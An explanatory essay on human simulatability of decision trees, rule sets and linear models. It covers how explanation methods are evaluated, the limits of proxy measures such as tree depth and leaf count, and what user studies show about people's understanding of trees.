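# Human simulatability of interpretable models as a basis for evaluating explanation methods

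## What simulatability is and how explanations are evaluated

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a machine-learning model's output for a given input, in reasonable time, from the model itself or from an explanation of it. It appeals to interpretability researchers, who try to make models understandable to people, partly because they can test it by showing someone the model and an input, asking for the output and checking the answer. These tests take time and money, and many researchers who propose a new way of explaining models skip them. They instead report a measure that a computer can calculate, such as the depth of a decision tree, and cite earlier user studies in which people managed to follow models of that kind. How well those studies justify skipping a new test depends on which models people saw and what they had to do with them.

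### One loan decision in four forms

A model, for present purposes, is a procedure that turns the facts about one case (the input) into an answer (the output), and that a computer has fitted to past data. A decision tree gets to the answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a bank has a very small one for loan applications:

- Is income above 40,000?
  - No: refuse.
  - Yes: is debt under 10,000?
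    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.

Each test and each answer is a node, and the answers at the ends are leaves. This tree has five nodes, three of them leaves, and its depth is two because no applicant faces more than two tests. An applicant who earns 52,000 and owes 14,000 goes on to the debt test because her income is above 40,000. Her debt is not under 10,000, so the output is "refuse". Working this out takes two comparisons and no arithmetic, and for someone who earns 30,000 it takes only one comparison.

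A rule set puts the same decision in a sentence: if income is above 40,000 and debt is under 10,000, approve; otherwise refuse. Rule sets usually have more lines than this. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, use the name "decision sets" and describe each line as an "or" of "ands" over the inputs, with an output attached. The reader scans for the line that fits the case and reads off the output. (In a rule *list* the order matters: the reader starts at the top and the first rule that fits decides.)

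A linear model has weights instead of tests. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Logistic regression is the version for yes-or-no answers: it squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes above 0.5. With income and debt in thousands, the bank's might be

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 3, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

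The applicant above scores 5.2 − 2.8 − 3 = −0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.35, so the linear model refuses her, as the tree does. Someone who earns 100,000 and owes 14,000 scores 4.2, which gives a probability above 0.98, so the linear model approves them, but the tree refuses. The linear model adds its terms, so a high income can make up for a debt, which can't happen in this tree. No choice of weights would reproduce the tree exactly.

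A neural network stacks sums of this kind. Each "hidden" node takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the commonest choice, anyway), and passes the result to the next layer. Two hidden nodes are enough for the loan tree, if all amounts are in whole thousands:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 41 - \text{income}), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ \text{debt} - 9), \quad \text{score} = 0.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

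with "approve" for any score above zero. For the same applicant, $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 5 and the score is −4.5, so the answer is again "refuse". This network agrees with the tree on every applicant, and anyone can compute it on the back of an envelope, though it takes some staring to see what the policy is.

It is also a hand-built example, and trained weights are rarely so easy to interpret. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave lay people a worksheet for running small trained networks by hand that assumed only a knowledge of arithmetic. Each page covered one layer. Participants multiplied across, added down, kept "the bigger number of 0 and Updated Total" and carried it to the next page. For the final squashing step, they could type the formula into a search engine.

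### Computing one output, reading the whole model

The most commonly cited definition of simulatability comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Under this definition, a person fully understands a model if they can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton connects this to the idea that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, which sounds stricter, but notes that a model can meet one condition without meeting the other.

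Decision trees show why the effort of computing one output should be distinguished from the effort of reading the whole model. In the loan tree, computing an output takes at most two tests and the whole model has only five nodes, so the difference hardly matters. But a full tree of depth $d$ has $2^{d+1} - 1$ nodes, while any one applicant still meets only $d$ tests. At depth ten, that is 2,047 nodes and ten tests. Someone could trace any applicant through such a tree in a minute or two and still not know the bank's lending policy, such as whether a person with large debts can ever get a loan. Tracing is enough for an applicant who wants to check her own refusal, but an auditor who suspects the policy is unfair needs the whole tree. In a linear model the two kinds of effort are nearly the same, because every weight affects every output unless its input is zero. This is one reason people call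 linear models with few weights more interpretable than those with many.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts the version of Lipton's definition in which a person inspects the entire model at once and calculates its output. It limits the maximum depth of its standard decision trees to ensure that they meet this definition. A cap on depth directly limits the number of tests per applicant, but it limits the size of the tree much more loosely, since a tree of depth six can still have 127 nodes.

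Lipton concedes that the word "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a minute and a day are only about three orders of magnitude apart. Even so, Lipton seems right to conclude that no family of models is interpretable in itself. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and the two-node network above is surely easier to follow than a tree with 2,047 nodes.

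The literature does not consistently treat simulatability as dependent on a model's size. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) does so in its definitions, under which a single perceptron (a network with one node) is simulatable and a rule system with too many rules is not. But when the survey classifies families of models, it counts trees, rules and linear models as simulatable if they are small enough and their inputs are readable enough, and multi-layer networks as not simulatable at any size.

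The definition also does not settle how to measure simulatability, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no specific protocol exists. One earlier study measured the absolute difference between a person's estimate and a linear model's output, while *Learning a Formula* counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Someone who understands roughly how a model behaves but is careless with arithmetic could do fairly well on the first measure and badly on the second.

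### What researchers ask participants

In forward simulation, a person gets an input and the model or explanation, and has to give the model's output. For example, a participant might have to say what a decision tree for loans outputs for an applicant who earns 52,000 and owes 14,000. If the tree refuses the loan, the correct answer is "refuse", even if the participant would approve it.

In verification, the person is given an input and a proposed output and checks whether the model would produce that output. *The system's answer for an applicant with an income of 45,000 and a debt of 12,000 is "approve". Does that match the tree's output?* The correct answer is no. This task comes from Lage and colleagues, who used it alongside the other two. With only two possible outputs, it is almost the same as forward simulation, since the obvious way to check "approve" is to run the tree and compare.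 The two tasks differ more when there are many possible outputs. In Lage and colleagues' simulation task, participants had to put together a recommendation themselves, which is more work than checking one already on the screen.

The literature uses the name "counterfactual simulation" for two tasks, both of which involve changes to the input. One is in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), where a person is given an input, an output and an explanation, and is asked what would have to change for the model to produce some other output. For example, suppose a bank uses a decision tree that refuses an applicant who earns 52,000 and owes 14,000. The person is asked what would have to be different for the tree to output "approve", and the answer is that her debt would have to fall below 10,000. A refused applicant would want to know the same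 thing. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses such an applicant to explain why people want explanations, since she may want to strengthen her next application or contest a false premise.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reverse the task. They change the input themselves and ask participants for the new output, for example *if her debt were 8,000, what would the tree's output be?* They prefer this form because it scales better than collecting people's own edits. Lage and colleagues also supply the change and ask whether it makes a difference. This task is much easier, at least when participants can see the whole tree, because they only have to run the tree a second time. To find a change themselves, they would have to search backwards from the "approve" leaf, and an applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 14,000 needs two changes at once.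 Random guessing also gets half the yes-or-no questions right, but it would do much worse at finding an edit. A high score on "counterfactual simulation" therefore means little unless we know which task was used.

### When the explanation is not the model

So far, people have been looking at the same tree that the bank uses to make decisions. Lipton calls this kind of understanding transparency and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, in which someone produces a separate account of a model that is too complicated to read. Nobody could step through a network with a million weights, so if the bank used one, it would have to offer something else. It could train a small tree, called a surrogate model, to imitate the network and show people that. It could also use LIME, which fits a short linear model to the network's behaviour near a single applicant. For a language model, the explanation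 might be the reasons that the model itself writes out.

The same loan tree could be the bank's model or an imitation of the network the bank uses. If it is the bank's model, anyone who traces it correctly will predict the bank's decision. If it imitates a network, correct tracing gives the tree's output, which matches the bank's decision only where the tree and the network agree. A study in which people trace trees accurately is therefore evidence that they can predict the bank's decisions in the first case, but only that they can predict the tree's output in the second.

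Research on post-hoc explanations also uses a looser definition of simulatability. Hase and Bansal count a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, even without stepping through its calculations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar notion, how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. It is hard to see how else the term could apply to a language model. But a person can meet the looser definition by developing an intuition for the model from examples, which would not satisfy Lipton's.

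Hase and Bansal note that a LIME explanation includes the probability the network assigns, so a participant asked to predict the output for the same applicant can read it off. Hase and Bansal therefore explain some inputs and test people on others. The loan tree doesn't raise this problem, because it covers every applicant, and finding the answer in it is the skill under test. Counterfactual questions also avoid this problem. In the setting that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts for language models, whoever makes the prediction sees the original input, the output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input.

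### Three levels of evaluation

Simulation tasks are one of several ways to evaluate an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluation methods by who takes part and what they do, and most later work has kept their scheme.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the bank, loan officers would work through real applications with the tree to consult, and the researchers would count how many of the tree's bad decisions the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by other humans. They also allow a shortened version of the task, to save the experts' time and widen the pool of volunteers. This level of evaluation still takes the most effort, because experts' time is scarce and the experiment needs careful design. It gives direct evidence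 that the explanation helps with that job, but it doesn't support claims about explanations in general.

*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Its methods include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and asking which of two explanations is better. Participants don't need expertise, so the study is cheaper and can be larger, and the experimenter can control conditions that a bank could not, such as how long people have to answer. Such studies support more general claims, for example about which form of explanation people follow best under time pressure. However, the results may not carry over to the application, because a volunteer who traces the loan tree without a mistake may not resemble a loan officer deciding whether to overrule it.

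The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats these levels roughly as a ladder, with evaluation getting closer to human needs and more expensive towards the top. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) argues that tests in real use can show that an explanation is intelligible but do not directly measure whether it is faithful, meaning whether it matches what the model computes. Loan officers might well do better work with an explanation that misdescribes the bank's network if it happens to give good advice about lending. Simulation is more likely to expose the error, because someone who relies on a wrong explanation of the network will tend to predict the wrong outputs. The middle level is therefore arguably the best one for testing what a person understands about a model.

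*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human participants, so there is no one to recruit or pay and no need for ethics approval. The researcher computes a property of the model or explanation, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, and uses it as a proxy for quality. The results directly support claims about optimisation, such as that one method finds shallower trees than another at the same accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this evaluation most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models in question, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning* would accept such measures only in addition to human-grounded studies. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) finds it difficult to base any claim about intelligibility or faithfulness on them. It suggests that they can perhaps assess only stability effectively, which is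 roughly whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

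## The argument from user studies to proxy measures

Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without human participants is most appropriate when earlier work, such as human-grounded experiments, has validated either the model class or the regularizer. A model class is a defined set of models, such as decision trees of depth at most four. A regularizer is a penalty that researchers add during training to favor simpler models, such as a penalty for each leaf in a decision tree.

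The condition allows two different inferences, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give an example of each, with the assumption behind it in brackets. Researchers may report better predictions from a kind of model that people can already interpret, which assumes that someone has run human experiments on the class. Or they may report that their method does better than others on a regularizer, for instance by producing sparser models, which assumes that someone has run human experiments on the regularizer. As optimisation problems, these are

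$$\min_{f \in C}\ \text{error}(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{f}\ \big[\text{error}(f) + \lambda\, \Omega(f)\big]$$

where $C$ is the validated class, $\Omega(f)$ is the regularizer (say, the number of leaves in the tree $f$) and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up to save one leaf. Once someone has settled on $C$ or $\Omega$, a computer can do the rest.

The condition does not specify what a validating experiment has to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the decision tree as their example of a proxy because researchers have considered trees interpretable in many situations. That is weaker than showing that people can simulate trees of a stated size.

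### Two imagined papers

Suppose researchers write a new algorithm for fitting decision trees of depth at most four. On a bank's past loan applications, the standard algorithm's tree predicts 81% of outcomes correctly and theirs predicts 85%. They cite a user study in which people traced trees of depth four with almost no mistakes, and conclude, without showing either tree to anyone, that theirs is more accurate and just as interpretable.

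They have to assume that the study applies to their tree. The study's participants saw only some of the trees in the class, and a tree of depth four can have from nine to 31 nodes. Perhaps the participants saw small trees, while the new algorithm is more accurate because it fills in every branch. Tracing one applicant would still take at most four tests, so that part of the conclusion probably holds. It is much less clear that people could still understand the whole lending policy.

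Now suppose another group designs an algorithm that penalizes every leaf in a tree. To reach 85% accuracy, the standard algorithm needs 14 leaves and theirs needs eight. This group doesn't test anyone either, but cites a study in which people made fewer mistakes on trees with fewer leaves, and concludes that its trees are easier to follow. That conclusion holds only if going from 14 leaves to eight makes a difference to people. If they already trace 14-leaf trees without error, the smaller trees might save them time but can't make them more accurate.

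### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument from an earlier user study to a new claim about people has up to five premises:

1. People can simulate models of the class.
2. The proxy measure tracks how well they do so.
3. The relation holds in the model family where researchers now apply the measure.
4. Someone who can follow the explanation can predict the model it explains.
5. Someone who can predict the model does better at the real task.

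The two inferences lean on different parts of this list.

| Premise | A more accurate model within a validated class | A better score on a validated regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can simulate the class | Always needed | Needed to claim that people can follow the models, but not to claim that they are easier than others |
| 2. The measure tracks performance | Needed only to stretch the class beyond the sizes people saw | Always needed |
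| 3. The relation holds in the new family | Needed if the user study tested another family | Needed if the user study tested another family |
| 4. Following the explanation means predicting the model | Needed if the explanation is not the model itself | Needed if the explanation is not the model itself |
| 5. Predicting the model helps with the task | Needed to claim a practical benefit | Needed to claim a practical benefit |

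The group with the leaf penalty would need premise 3 if it switched to linear models, counted non-zero weights instead of leaves, and still cited the study of trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise a doubt about such moves when they ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical examples against which a model compares new cases).

Premise 4 holds automatically when the bank makes its decisions with the same tree that people see, but not when the tree is a surrogate model for a neural network.

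A loan officer who could predict every refusal the tree makes might still be no better at the real task of spotting the mistaken ones. The validation condition does not strictly require evidence about the real task, because a human-grounded experiment satisfies it. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also want performance on proxies to reflect performance in real settings, and they list which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research. They treat the relevance of properties such as sparsity as a hypothesis that researchers have to establish for each task. On that view, nobody can validate sparsity for all tasks at once, and premise 5 is always required.

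### Why a correlation is not enough

The natural way to validate a proxy measure is to show people many models and check that they are better at simulating the ones that score lower on it. Even a perfect result would not justify the paper that uses the leaf penalty.

In a hypothetical example, each leaf in a tree from the standard algorithm adds exactly one percentage point to people's error rate, so a 14-leaf tree produces 14% errors. A new algorithm reduces the tree to eight leaves by using harder tests, such as "is income minus three times debt above 20,000?" instead of "is debt under 10,000?" Leaf count also correlates perfectly with error rate among the new algorithm's trees, but each leaf adds three points, so the eight-leaf tree produces 24% errors despite being smaller.

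Medical researchers know this problem from surrogate endpoints, which are outcomes that a trial can observe sooner or more cheaply than the one that matters. (They have nothing to do with surrogate models.) *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes the argument with two straight lines of different slope, one for the treated group and one for the control group. One way to rule out the reversal is the Prentice criterion, under which the true outcome $T$, given the surrogate endpoint $S$, does not depend on the treatment $Z$:

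$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

For trees, this means that once we know the number of leaves, knowing which algorithm built the tree tells us nothing more about people's performance. This doesn't hold for the harder questions. A user study that draws all its trees from one algorithm can't test the criterion, however strong the correlation it finds. Researchers could also estimate each line from earlier studies, but the 2003 paper argues that this is unlikely to work because each earlier study is likely to produce a different line.

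The same paper gives a real case in which relying on the surrogate led to the wrong conclusion. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of cardiovascular events. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, and partly for that reason people long assumed that it would protect the heart. A randomised trial then found that it increased cardiac events. Cholesterol had seemed a good measure for statins but was misleading for hormone therapy, and a measure that works for trees could likewise mislead when applied to linear models. The analogy is imperfect, since anyone can see that a tree's questions have become harder, while a drug's harmful pathway may stay hidden for years.

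An experiment showing that people do better when trees are deliberately shortened would help, but it would not settle the matter. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a treatment can raise a surrogate and still worsen the outcome, even when the surrogate has a positive causal effect on the outcome on average. Shortening might help a great deal with some trees and do slight harm with others, for instance by removing a test that made the policy easier to grasp. An algorithm that shortened only the trees where shortening does harm would improve the measure but leave people worse off.

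Optimisation makes this more likely. The correlation comes from trees that nobody built to score well, whereas an algorithm with a leaf penalty searches a huge number of trees for low scores, including trees that are short for the wrong reasons. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, describe this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure loses its value as people aim for it. They took ten systems from the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a benchmark where a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores those sentences against the ones human annotators chose, and these scores correlated poorly with crowdworkers' ratings of the systems' explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a similar result for rationales, the parts of a text that supposedly account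 for a model's output. Simple methods reached better and sometimes near-optimal scores without producing rationales that anyone would reasonably call more faithful.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed scores for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings. The correlations were generally small and varied with the dataset, and combining several scores did not reliably help. Rating an explanation is different from predicting a model's output, and none of these results concerns the size of a tree, so they don't show that leaf counts fail as a proxy. But they do make it unwise to assume that premise 2 holds for a measure nobody has checked.

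### Claims that need fewer premises

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the claim of a piece of research match its evaluation. The group with the 85% tree can therefore say, without testing anyone, that it fits more accurate trees of depth four, because it has measured their accuracy by computer. The group with the leaf penalty can say that its trees have fewer leaves. Neither claim depends on any of the five premises. A group needs those premises when it uses words like "interpretable" or suggests that loan officers will benefit.

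Evaluation without people has two further uses that do not depend on validation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that it may be appropriate when a method is not yet mature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The case for using it on immature methods is mostly practical. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects arguments that early user studies can kill off creative ideas, and that small parameter changes produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. A computed measure is a sensible way to decide which of these to pursue, but it doesn't become evidence about people when the method matures. Similarly, if it would be wrong to give doctors a possibly misleading explanation during real treatment, that is a good reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't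 make the proxy any less uncertain.

Nauta and colleagues also report a more basic objection, that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect over ones that reflect the model better. This seems right about studies that ask people which explanation they like, but it applies much less to forward simulation, where a plausible but wrong explanation lowers the participant's score.

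### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose replacing some of these assumptions with data. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method, where each entry records how well people did the task with that method. One entry might record how well trees of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

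Researchers could then look for a small number of latent factors that account for the entries. In the usual form of matrix factorisation, the entry for task $i$ and method $j$ is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} u_{ik}\, v_{jk}$$

where $u_{ik}$ is how much task $i$ calls for factor $k$ and $v_{jk}$ is how much method $j$ supplies it. Recommender systems predict people's taste in films this way. Given a new task, researchers would try a few methods on it, estimate its $u$ values from the results and use them to predict how the remaining methods would do.

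Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at the factors. Tasks may differ in whether people need to understand the whole model or one decision, how much time they have, how expert they are, and which part of the problem the designers failed to specify and how badly. Methods may differ in their cognitive chunks, the units of information that a person handles as one item. These chunks may vary in what they are, how many there are, whether they build on one another, and how they combine. How well people cope with uncertainty may matter too. Depth and leaf counts capture at most the number of chunks and perhaps a little of their structure. The harder questions in the invented example change what a chunk is but not how many there are.

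Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that filling in the matrix would take substantial resources, because every entry needs a real application. They suggest testing the guesses about factors in less demanding human-grounded experiments. A study of people tracing trees could therefore help show which factors matter, but it would not fill in an entry. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, use the factors differently. They propose asking users what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to meet that specification, instead of starting from a familiar class such as trees. This avoids assuming that one validated class will suit everybody, but someone still has to check that the users understand what they asked for.

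### How often papers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, 33% had only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or roughly 5% of all papers. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

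Moshkovitz and colleagues more recently reviewed 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The 11% may not be a decline from the older review's 22%, since the two reviews cover different conferences and only the older one was limited to papers that introduce a method. The newer review also used a language model to code the papers. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 checks, but these were sampled at random across 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies.

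Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainability they found in the Scopus database, 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 (0.7%) had run one. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that said only "user study". Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%, which is close to the newer conference figure. They also found that many of the human evaluations were weak, with some asking participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

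None of these reviews counts how many papers without a user study could have pointed to a validated class. They count a paper on shallow trees that cites a good study of shallow trees the same as one that cites nothing. But the reasons researchers give are not encouraging. Both Nauta and colleagues and Suh and colleagues found papers that skipped evaluation with people because the model was supposedly interpretable by design, and Suh and colleagues found others that treated conciseness as an obvious sign of clarity. Those papers assert that people can simulate the class, or that the measure tracks how well they do, without the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition requires.

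## What user studies show about people's understanding of decision trees and rules

The most detailed evidence for the first premise, that people can simulate models of the class, comes from a survey about trees that classify animals as, for example, mammals, birds or fish. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave a 98-question survey to data-mining and AI researchers in Slovenia and to staff and students of an informatics department in Croatia. Sixty-nine people took part and 52 finished. Those who finished were 19 people with a doctorate in data mining, 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course in it, and seven IT specialists with little or no experience of decision trees.

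### Four tasks on small trees

The survey's "classify" task is forward simulation. Respondents saw a tree and a table of ten facts about an animal, and gave the class that the tree assigns to it. In the "validate" task, they used the tree to check a general statement, such as that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe. The "explain" task is the harder kind of counterfactual simulation, in which people look for the change themselves. Respondents were given an animal and a class that the tree does not assign to it, and marked which facts would have to change for the animal to get that class, which would have to stay the same and which made no difference. For "discover", Piltaver and colleagues built trees that send most members of a class to one leaf and a few unusual ones to another, such as birds that can't fly in one tree, and respondents had to name the property that made those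 few unusual.

| Task | All respondents | Data-mining experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 97.6% correct | 99% | about 97% |
| Validate | 96.0% | same as students | same as experts |
| Explain | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Discover | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

People who know how decision trees work can evidently trace them. In a study by Piltaver and colleagues, participants took about 18 seconds on average to classify each animal. They were slower when the answer lay deeper in the tree, but they did not make more mistakes. The researchers attributed the few errors to random slips.

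The students did much worse on the discover task, getting more than a third of the answers wrong on trees with at most 11 leaves. Some of these errors have little to do with simulation, because the odd property is not an output of the tree, and finding it requires interpreting the counts of training cases in each node. But the task also makes people go through more of the tree than tracing does, and it is the closest of the four to what an auditor would do with a bank's lending policy.

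Even the 97.6% is hard to interpret, because everybody knows something about animals. If the table says that an animal has feathers, a respondent can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. Piltaver and colleagues wanted a subject that all the respondents knew, so that unfamiliarity would not affect the results. That makes sense for comparing trees with each other, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from using the tree. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, avoided the problem by asking about invented aliens, whose food preferences nobody could know in advance.

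The students' scores on the later tasks may also be too high, because 15 of the 41 students answered only the classification questions, and those who continued were probably more motivated or better at the tasks.

### Trees compared with tables and rules

A high score on trees doesn't show that a tree is the best thing to give people. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared binary trees with decision tables and two kinds of rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. As a table, the bank's loan tree looks like this:

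| Income above 40,000? | Debt under 10,000? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | either | refuse |
| Yes | Yes | approve |
| Yes | No | refuse |

Every applicant matches exactly one row, which makes this a "single-hit" table. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues found that the students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and clearly preferred tables in a vote afterwards. The students may still have followed the trees well enough, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that trees are the better format.

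People also find some forms of rules easier to understand than others. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared decision sets with rule lists, where the order of the rules matters. Lage and colleagues report that people were faster and more accurate at describing the local decision boundaries of decision sets, which are roughly where the model's output changes from one class to another. The likely reason is that a rule in a list depends on the rules before it. For example, the bank's list might begin "if income is 40,000 or less, refuse" and continue "otherwise, if debt is under 10,000, approve". The second rule seems to depend only on debt, but it approves nobody on a low income. This isn't a problem for a reader who traces one applicant from the top, but a reader describing who gets a loan has to combine the two rules. An advantage in describing a model may therefore not carry over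 to forward simulation.

People can misread even a single rule. In ordinary speech, "customers in London and Paris" means customers in either city, so someone might think "income above 40,000 and debt under 10,000" covers applicants who meet only one condition. In a doctoral thesis on how cognitive biases affect people's understanding of learned rules, Kliegr (2017) collected nearly 3,000 judgments and found limited evidence that people misunderstand "and" in this context.

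### Predicting a simulated car

The respondents in the animal survey all had a background in computing. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested a broader group of 231 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway, then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of the car's policy, the procedure that selects its actions. Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements with the same logic, a written description of the tree, or a simplified and indented version of that description.

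People got an estimated 1.3 more predictions right with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the original text, which are large differences for only four questions. The format may not explain all of the difference, because the tree and the program specify the policy exactly, whereas the original text was a crowdworker's description of a tree. Tambwekar and colleagues kept only descriptions they judged accurate, but an accurate description can still be vague about a case that comes up in a clip.

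They also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the participant's confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and the first subscript is 1 for the round without the explanation and 2 for the round with it. Participants scored higher with both trees and programs than with the simplified text, but those with little experience of computer science scored higher with the simplified text than with either the tree or the program.

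That reversal counts against the claim that trees suit the general public, though it may partly reflect confidence. Suppose someone gets two of four predictions right in both rounds, with a confidence of 0.6 throughout, except that the explanation raises it to 1 on the two correct answers. Their score rises by 0.8 even though they predict the car's behavior no better. People with little programming experience may have felt more confident with plain English. Still, some participants without that experience clearly struggled with the code, and one said it made them second-guess their first choice.

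Participants also had to work out the input from a video, judging where the other cars were and how fast they were moving. Someone could follow the tree perfectly and still predict the wrong action after misjudging a distance. The animal survey gave participants the facts in a table. The car study is closer to how people encounter autonomous systems, but it is a less direct test of whether they can follow a tree.

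### Preference and performance

In the car study, the tree led to more correct predictions overall, but participants rated the simplified text as more useful, so a researcher who had only asked for ratings would have recommended the text.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) is one of the earliest studies in the area. According to Piltaver and colleagues, 50 students compared pairs of models, drawn from three algorithms that learn trees and three that learn rules, and chose the one in each pair that was easier to understand. The students tended to favour trees. They did not have to work out a model's output, so the result shows how understandable the models seemed to them but is little evidence of whether they could simulate them.

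Ratings also didn't match performance in the animal survey. After the other tasks, respondents rated how comprehensible they found 11 trees, and the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating. Over 90% found a tree with four leaves more comprehensible than one with ten. Yet the number of leaves had only a limited effect on how many questions people got right. It did affect how long they took and how difficult they found the questions, except when the question was trivial. The ratings probably reflect effort more than error, so they can't be used to show that people make fewer mistakes with smaller trees.

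Opinions about shape were more divided. Piltaver and colleagues showed respondents a tree with nine leaves and three-way branches next to a deeper version with only two-way branches. While 42% saw little or no difference, the rest split evenly between those who found the first tree more or much more comprehensible and those who said the same of the second. Averaging these ratings would make shape seem unimportant, even though most respondents had a definite preference.

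Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people for *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training. Participants selected and sorted cards that each showed one form of explanation, for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Decision trees and decision rules were among the 12 forms. The researchers had chosen the forms beforehand, so it was their own judgement that trees require no technical knowledge. Card sorting can show what people want from an explanation, but it doesn't test whether they can trace a tree correctly.

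### What the studies held fixed

| Study | Participants | Models | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piltaver and colleagues | 69 people with a computing background | Trees with 3 to 11 leaves | Answered questions about a tree and rated trees |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Business students new to all the formats | Tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules | Classified cases, checked statements and compared models |
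| Allahyari and Lavesson | 50 students | Trees and rules from six algorithms | Said which of two models was easier to understand |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 online workers | A tree, a program and two texts | Predicted a car's next actions |
| Jin and colleagues | 32 lay people | Cards showing 12 forms of explanation | Sorted cards and gave interviews |

The largest tree in the animal survey had 20 nodes, and the deepest applied seven tests to some animals. A full tree of depth seven has 255 nodes. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people can trace one case through seven tests, but very little evidence that they can read a whole tree of that depth. Piltaver and colleagues kept the trees small so that the text would stay readable, and they argue that people rarely use large trees in practice. They also warn against extending the results to more complex trees.

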